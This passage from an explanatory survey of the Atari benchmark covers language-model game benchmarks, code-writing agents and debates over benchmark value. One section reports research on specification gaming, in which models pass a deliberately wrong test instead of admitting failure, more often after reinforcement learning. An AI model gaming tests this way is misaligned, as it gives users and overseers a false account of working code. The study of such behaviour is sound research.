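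To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about short sequences from ten of the games. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | What is on the screen | Which way it is moving | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 91 | 74 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 91 | 73 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | 100 | 69 | 82 |
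| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 65 | 72 | 67 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified objects perfectly but often got their direction wrong. In one Breakout run, it described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the bat right five times. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. A second model acting as judge attributed 66 of 100 bad turns by GPT-5.4 to a mistaken view of the game's state, which longer reasoning does not necessarily correct, and only 15 to poor planning from a correct view.

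The judge also examined 300 randomly chosen turns by three models and found 106 failures. Of these, 41 involved motion, three involved exploration and one involved misunderstanding the rules. For DQN and its successors, exploration was the main obstacle. Part of the difference comes from AtariBench's design. It provides the rules and tries to avoid games with sparse feedback, and its 20 games do not include Montezuma's Revenge. Thirty seconds of play is also too short to explore far.

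Memory sometimes made play worse. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as still on the chicken's right after the car had crossed to the left, apparently because earlier pictures in the prompt showed it on the right. When the researchers repeated 28 questionable cases, the models made spatial errors in 39% of them with the full history and in 11% with only the current picture. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the entire run as one growing conversation, it spent nearly half of its later turns in Breakout doing nothing. With the shorter, organised history, it did nothing less than 1% of the time.

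AtariBench's results cover models from the first half of 2026 at the latest. Its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, against 74% for the best model tested as a player. AtariBench did not test GPT-5.6 Sol as a player and did not include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so the gap it reports between language models and specialists is probably out of date.

### Programs that play Atari

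A language model can also write a program that plays the game, so that the model doesn't have to look at every frame. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) had a model repeatedly improve Python programs for Atari games and achieved results competitive with deep reinforcement learning. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) applied the idea to all 57 standard games, using GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

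In Breakout, for example, the model's first program found the ball and the bat and predicted where the ball would land. An improved version scored 387, then stopped gaining points because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. After examining a video and a log of the last moves, the model added a rule that shifts the bat's target slightly when no points have come for a while, so that the ball leaves at a new angle. This raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and further adjustments raised it to 864, the game's maximum.

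For the full set of games, Weng started six runs each, three that read the screen and three that read the console's memory. The prompt forbade training a neural network or reading the game's code, and nobody gave hints during the runs. The screen-reading programs reached a median human-normalised score of 81% after about 9.7 million steps, while two standard versions of PPO reached about 88% and 92% after 10 million. After one million steps, the programs were well ahead of both. Choosing the best of all six runs for each game gives 118%, but that figure partly reflects luck.

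The comparison counts only steps in the game, not the computation GPT-5.4 used to read logs and write code, or what it had learned in training about how Breakout works. The programs did relatively well on Skiing and Tennis, where learning agents had struggled with late penalties and unplayed serves, but did much worse than PPO on Atlantis and Video Pinball.

Montezuma's Revenge again exposed a weakness. One run scored 400 points, the value of the first key and one door, by replaying a fixed route of 86 short action sequences. Weng had switched sticky actions off and presents the route as a limit of the method. With sticky actions on, the route would probably fail for the same reason the Brute did.

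GPT-5.4 misjudges where objects are when it plays Atari games directly, but the code it writes to play them calculates their positions exactly. A benchmark score for such a model therefore depends partly on whether the test allows it to write code or requires it to play directly.

Researchers have also applied the same approach to multiplayer games, which the ALE left out. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games with independently written partners. These programs did better than the learning methods in all three versions of one game, and they ran without a language model once written.

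### How often agents cheat

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models game their tasks, something nobody ever established for Atari agents. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) presents eight situations in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, the model has to solve a programming problem, but a test expects a wrong answer. The model is allowed to give up and say so. If it submits code that passes every test, including the wrong one, the researchers count it as gaming the task.

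All of the leading models tested did this at least sometimes in most of the situations, Grok 4 most often and two Claude models least. A comparison of four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks found that the training raised the rate by 32% to 170%. The effect was strongest on programming tasks, which are common in such training. This connects the new problem with the old one, since the models had learned from automatic rewards, as Atari agents do, and then behaved the same way on tasks they had not trained on.

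Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how long six of the models could reason. All six gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three the difference could be due to chance. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, cut the rate of gaming substantially but not to zero.

The gap between Grok 4 and the Claude models suggests that cheating depends partly on how a company trains each model and is not an inevitable result of capability. The researchers designed the situations to offer a chance to cheat, so ordinary work would probably give lower rates. The models date from 2025, so the ranking may have changed. Even so, these rates are more informative than anything available for Atari.

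### What recurs and what is new

Researchers have kept reporting a single headline number through every change of benchmark. "Percentage solved" has replaced "median human-normalised score", but it leaves out much the same information: the harness, the number of attempts and which tasks the agent failed. Benchmarks also still use a shared interface. AtariBench connects to the ALE through Gymnasium, and lmgame-Bench copies Gym's design for games unrelated to Atari. A few hard tasks still attract a disproportionate share of researchers, as Montezuma's Revenge did. If an agent kills the Ender Dragon in Minecraft or retrieves NetHack's amulet, there is the same risk that it succeeded because of help designed for that one game.

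Commercial interest in agent benchmarks is stronger than it was in the ALE's early years, though Google used DQN in its publicity even then. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* cites the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 among the reasons to use the product. OpenAI also helped create SWE-bench Verified, competed on it and then declared that it was no longer useful. The company may well have been right about the benchmark's faults. DeepMind had no comparable role in the ALE, which came from a university.

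The largest change is that tests now stay useful for less time. Agents outscored the human tester on all 57 Atari games in 2020, but researchers kept using the games by limiting how much agents could play, adding sticky actions or altering the games. This worked because every new agent began knowing nothing. A language model cannot be returned to that state, and once the answers to a public test are in its training data, changing the rules doesn't remove them. Benchmark makers therefore have to write new tasks and keep them secret. ARC-AGI-3 did both and still lasted less than a year because the models had become good enough to solve it.

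## Researchers' arguments over whether the focus was worthwhile

Two researchers who took part in the turn to game-playing agents now describe it differently. On his personal website, Bellemare calls the ALE "the Atari 2600 benchmark that launched deep reinforcement learning". Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that the field's turn to Atari around 2013 "was a misstep" and that OpenAI repeated it in its early years.

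### What a shared test made possible

In 2017 Machado and colleagues restated the original case for the ALE, that its games were varied, difficult and independently designed, and added that it had encouraged researchers to build more generally competent agents. Michael Bowling, another of the ALE's designers, stresses in Amii's *The Untold Story of the Atari Benchmark* (2024) that researchers can try many more ideas if a result takes a day or a week instead of a year.

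A shared test also makes claims easier to check. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens without one in research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. Researchers in that field often use the same public datasets, but they differ in how they divide them into training and test data and in how they measure success. Changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers then tend to find the set-up that suits their method, which slows progress while making it look fast.

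Atari researchers could settle some disputes that would have dragged on in a field without a shared measure. Van Hasselt and colleagues, for example, could test SimPLe's reported advantage over Rainbow on the same 26 games. But the ALE was only partly a shared measure, because test procedures differed between papers. Dehghani and colleagues cite these differences, which Machado and colleagues had listed, as an example of loose rules. Researchers had noticed the problem by 2015, when a workshop on general competence in video games discussed the need for standard rules.

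### Who could afford to take part

A single Atari experiment is cheap, but a set of experiments that reviewers will accept may not be. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated the cost of providing convincing evidence for Rainbow. Each game took about five days on a Tesla P100 graphics processor, and they assumed five runs on each of 57 games:

$$5 \times 57 \times 5 = 1{,}425 \text{ days} = 34{,}200 \text{ hours}$$

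One of these processors cost about $6,000, or roughly 20 months' pay at the average South American minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the runs needed to tune the agent. Obando-Ceron and Castro also reported that major conferences seldom accepted a new method without results on Atari or a similarly demanding benchmark.

The 34,200-hour estimate differs from the computing time DeepMind actually used, because the Rainbow paper used only one run per game and the estimate leaves out the six reduced versions. Most of the estimated time comes from the conventions of using 57 games and 200 million frames. Hardware and software have improved, but even with Clark and colleagues' faster agent, five runs on all 57 games would take one desktop computer up to nine months.

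Obando-Ceron and Castro then asked whether a poorer laboratory could have reached Rainbow's conclusions. They repeated the study on four small problems, including Mountain Car, with 100 runs of each. The slowest took under two hours on an ordinary processor. They also used MinAtar, which reduces five Atari games to a 10-by-10 grid. The main conclusion held, since combining all of Rainbow's parts again gave the best agent overall. But predicting the distribution of returns, one of the more valuable parts on Atari, sometimes lowered the score when they added it to DQN alone. Obando-Ceron and Castro also concede that revisiting a discovery is much easier than making it.

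Obando-Ceron and Castro's most useful finding depended on testing both small and large problems. DQN agents usually train with the Huber loss, a formula that limits the influence of very large errors. On the small problems, DQN did much better with the plain squared error. Obando-Ceron and Castro checked this on 60 Atari games and found that squared error with the newer optimiser Adam clearly beat the Huber loss with RMSProp, the optimiser DeepMind had used. With RMSProp, the Huber loss tended to be better, which explains DeepMind's choice. They wanted reviewers to stop dismissing work on small problems, but were not asking for less emphasis on large benchmarks.

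Sharing old results can also reduce the computing that research requires. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) presents a collection of detailed experiment records, so that a researcher with little computing power doesn't have to rerun every earlier method.

### Choosing the tasks and choosing the winner

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method can become popular partly because the accepted tasks happen to suit it. They call this the benchmark lottery. They ranked 55 language models on each possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, which has eight language tasks. Six different models came first on at least one of the 70 sets.

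They also examined 46 Atari games, using published scores for seven methods that learn from recorded play. For each game, they compared the ranking of the methods with their ranking by median score across all the games. Kendall's rank correlation measures the agreement:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

*C* is the number of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. The average was about 0.49. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so a typical game's ranking matched the overall ranking on about 16 pairs and reversed five.

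This is good evidence against relying on one game, but weaker evidence against the whole suite, since a median over 46 games smooths out many of these differences. But the median cannot correct for what all the games have in common. Dehghani and colleagues point out that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing pieces of text, which favours Transformers, the networks behind modern language models. The ALE's fixed list of joystick actions similarly favoured Q-learning.

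Researchers also develop tricks for an established benchmark over time, and new kinds of methods may be unable to use them. This puts a method such as Farebrother and Castro's untuned continuous-control agent at a disadvantage from the start.

One response is to stop giving every game equal weight. Suppose agent A scores 1.0 on one game and 0.2 on another, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights A wins, by 0.6 to 0.5. If the second game counts for 70%, B wins by 0.54 to 0.44. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a method that treats the choice of weights as a contest. In simplified form, one player chooses a mixture *p* of agents to get the highest score, and an opponent chooses the weights *w* to make that score as low as possible:

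$$\max_p \min_w \sum_i p_i \sum_j w_j\, x_{ij}$$

$x_{ij}$ is agent *i*'s average score on game *j*. In the example, the opponent puts 40% of the weight on the first game and 60% on the second. Both agents then score 0.52, so neither can win through a lucky choice of weights.

This fairer comparison takes more runs. Jordan and colleagues ran eight algorithms on 14 small problems, about 334,000 times for each combination, then drew smaller samples to see what researchers with fewer runs would have concluded. The usual confidence intervals were unreliable below about 100 runs when the problems had equal weights. Finding the best algorithm under the opponent's weights could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was clearly ahead on every problem. At five days a run, 100 runs on each of 57 Atari games would take 78 years on one P100 GPU.

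Jordan and colleagues' threshold of 100 runs may not apply to Atari, because they used the ordinary mean and much simpler problems. Agarwal and colleagues needed only about ten runs per game to get fairly reliable confidence intervals with the interquartile mean.

### Measuring and explaining

Jordan and colleagues' deeper objection is that benchmarks show which algorithm scored best but leave researchers to guess why, which would be true even if computing were free. They surveyed 144 experimental papers from NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 131 compared performance on benchmarks, while only 51 included an experiment designed to find out how an algorithm works.

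Jordan and colleagues demonstrated such an experiment in a small grid of four rooms, where a reward of 5 was ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 was seventeen steps away. One agent received a bonus for actions it had seldom tried. Another sometimes began an episode in a place it had seldom visited, a simpler version of Go-Explore's method. The researchers measured how close each agent's policy came to the best possible one from every square, including squares it would rarely reach in normal play. Restarting from seldom-visited places improved the policy over more of the grid than ordinary training did. No agent came close to the best policy everywhere, and the researchers suggested an explanation that a further experiment could test.

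They could not have learned this from a leaderboard. But the grid is small enough for the agent to store a value for every square, so the result might not hold for a neural network that takes screen images as input. Jordan and colleagues would therefore keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment.

Their survey also shows that a paper can both measure and explain. The two groups of papers add up to 182, so at least 38 of the 144 papers did both. Much Atari research did too, including the work on overestimation that led to Double DQN. Jordan and colleagues themselves cite Bellemare and colleagues' comparison of pseudo-counts with actual visits as an example of good practice. The ALE allowed such experiments, but they were usually harder to publish than a higher median score.

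### Sixty games and general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of tasks can represent general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They compare the museum to datasets such as ImageNet, a particular selection of photographs that researchers treat as a test of visual understanding in general.

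The problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what researchers claim it measures. Raji and colleagues accept that shared tests worked well for speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the test closely resembled the job. They object to extending the practice to "general" abilities that nobody has defined. They argue that the tasks in such benchmarks are often whatever the makers found interesting or convenient.

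They limit their case studies to datasets and mention Atari only in passing, but the argument applies to much of what researchers claimed for the ALE. Its founding paper is subtitled "An Evaluation Platform for General Agents". The 50 original test games were less arbitrary than many collections, because Naddaf drew them at random from a longer list. A random draw supports conclusions about the other games on that list, but not about tasks such as driving or office work.

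A finite test can show that an agent is not general. DQN's failure on Montezuma's Revenge showed this about DQN, regardless of how the designers had picked the game. The ALE was therefore better at exposing an agent's limits than at proving its generality. Machado and colleagues came close to saying this when they wrote that agents should ideally be tested on entirely new problems, but that this was impractical.

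Other benchmarks raise the same problem. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) examines Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and asks what reinforcement learning benchmarks are supposed to represent and what the field's underlying goals are. Replacing Atari with another popular suite would not answer either question.

### Castro's defence of a saturated suite

Castro, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees with Jordan and colleagues that the field has overvalued performance, but wants researchers to keep using the ALE. Castro recalls on the blog psc-g that colleagues said "Atari is solved" and reviewers rejected papers for focusing on Atari. A few years earlier, Obando-Ceron and Castro had complained that reviewers insisted on large benchmarks.

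Castro replies that the ALE may have outlived its usefulness if the goal was to play Atari well, but argues that the goal was to learn how to build reliable agents. High scores can hide how unreliable agents are. Castro and colleagues trained two related agents more than 108,000 times, varying 12 settings across 26 games. The best settings were mostly similar for both agents but often differed between games. They also changed with the length of training, so settings tuned on 100,000 steps might work badly for 10 million.

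A familiar benchmark helps with this kind of work because researchers know how standard agents behave on it. Javed and colleagues chose ALE games for their joystick robot partly for that reason. One of those colleagues, the programmer John Carmack, has reservations about simulated games. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) summarises a talk in which he argued that AI research had become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, which wait for the agent to act.

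Castro expects insights from Atari to carry over to language models, but does not test this directly. Negative findings carry over more safely than positive ones. If the best settings change between two Atari games, researchers can't expect them to suit a robot without retuning, but even a setting that works on every Atari game might fail on the robot.

Known exploits contradict Castro's argument that a benchmark's makers should ideally develop it independently of reinforcement learning "to avoid faulty reward functions". Castro cites OpenAI's account of CoastRunners, but CoastRunners was an existing game, so the example shows that a game designed for people can have a faulty reward for an agent. The exploits in Q\*bert and Bank Heist are further examples.

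Using games made by independent designers protects against experimenter's bias, but the score may not capture everything a player is supposed to do, because the designers wrote it for people who might also want to see the next level. Researchers added other faults by clipping rewards. Games that have entertained many players may still contain fewer serious faults than tasks a researcher wrote in a week, but nobody has tested this by counting exploits in both kinds of benchmark with the same method.

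Castro, Jordan and colleagues, and Raji and colleagues mostly blame how researchers use benchmarks. Carmack partly blames the simulation itself, and Karpathy objects to games as a route to useful agents.

### What the field might have done instead

ishankhire (2026), in *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, a listener's summary of the interview, gives Karpathy's reasons. Karpathy did not see how skill at games would help an agent do a job such as accounting, and worked instead on agents that used web pages. That was also too early. An agent clicking at random almost never earned a reward, and it first needed the general knowledge that later came from training on text.

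Later results support part of this argument. Language models trained on text about NetHack and Minecraft achieved goals in those games that agents trained from scratch had not come close to. These results don't show that work on Atari delayed language models. OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018, while it was also working on Dota 2, and nobody knows whether dropping the work on games would have sped up its language research.

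In response to the claim that language models have made games irrelevant, Castro points out that those models depend on decades of research done for other purposes. He argues that concentrating on one approach means missing unexpected breakthroughs. This is a good reason to continue some work on games, but in 2016 it would have been an equally good reason to spend less effort on Atari.

Raji and colleagues cite research on how chess led AI researchers in the 1960s to concentrate on searching deep trees of moves and neglect other problems, but they also accept that the current deep learning movement would not have been possible without ImageNet. Dehghani and colleagues ask how much progress the same time, computing power and talent would have produced on other methods, but they cannot calculate it. The closest comparison is their example of recommender systems, where the lack of a standard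 test did not lead to healthy variety. However, that field also has to predict what real people will click on, so it is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning would have developed without Atari.

### How far to trust the participants

Many of the people best placed to judge the ALE have a stake in its reputation. Bellemare's statement that it launched deep reinforcement learning comes from a page about his own achievements. According to the same page, the DQN paper made the ALE popular, and Castro also dates the field's growth from DQN. Both accounts fit the timing, but neither separates the benchmark's effect from that of DQN, its most famous agent.

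Bowling recalls, "I wasn't really trying to change RL research." This is a believable account of how the project began, partly because Bowling could have claimed more credit. It fits less well with the 2013 paper, which proposed a way for the whole field to evaluate its agents.

The critics have interests too. Jordan and colleagues recommend the kind of experiment they do themselves, though institutional rivalry is an unlikely motive, since three of the five work at the University of Alberta, where the ALE began. Karpathy had backed a different project and was speaking after language models had succeeded, though he admits that his own choice was premature.

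The researchers involved are good sources on what they intended, what they tried and what reviewers demanded, but they have no special knowledge of what would have happened without the ALE. Their accounts are most convincing when they go against their own interests, as when three of the ALE's designers conceded the limits of game scores, or when Castro, who wants researchers to keep using the games, published rankings that changed with the choice of games.
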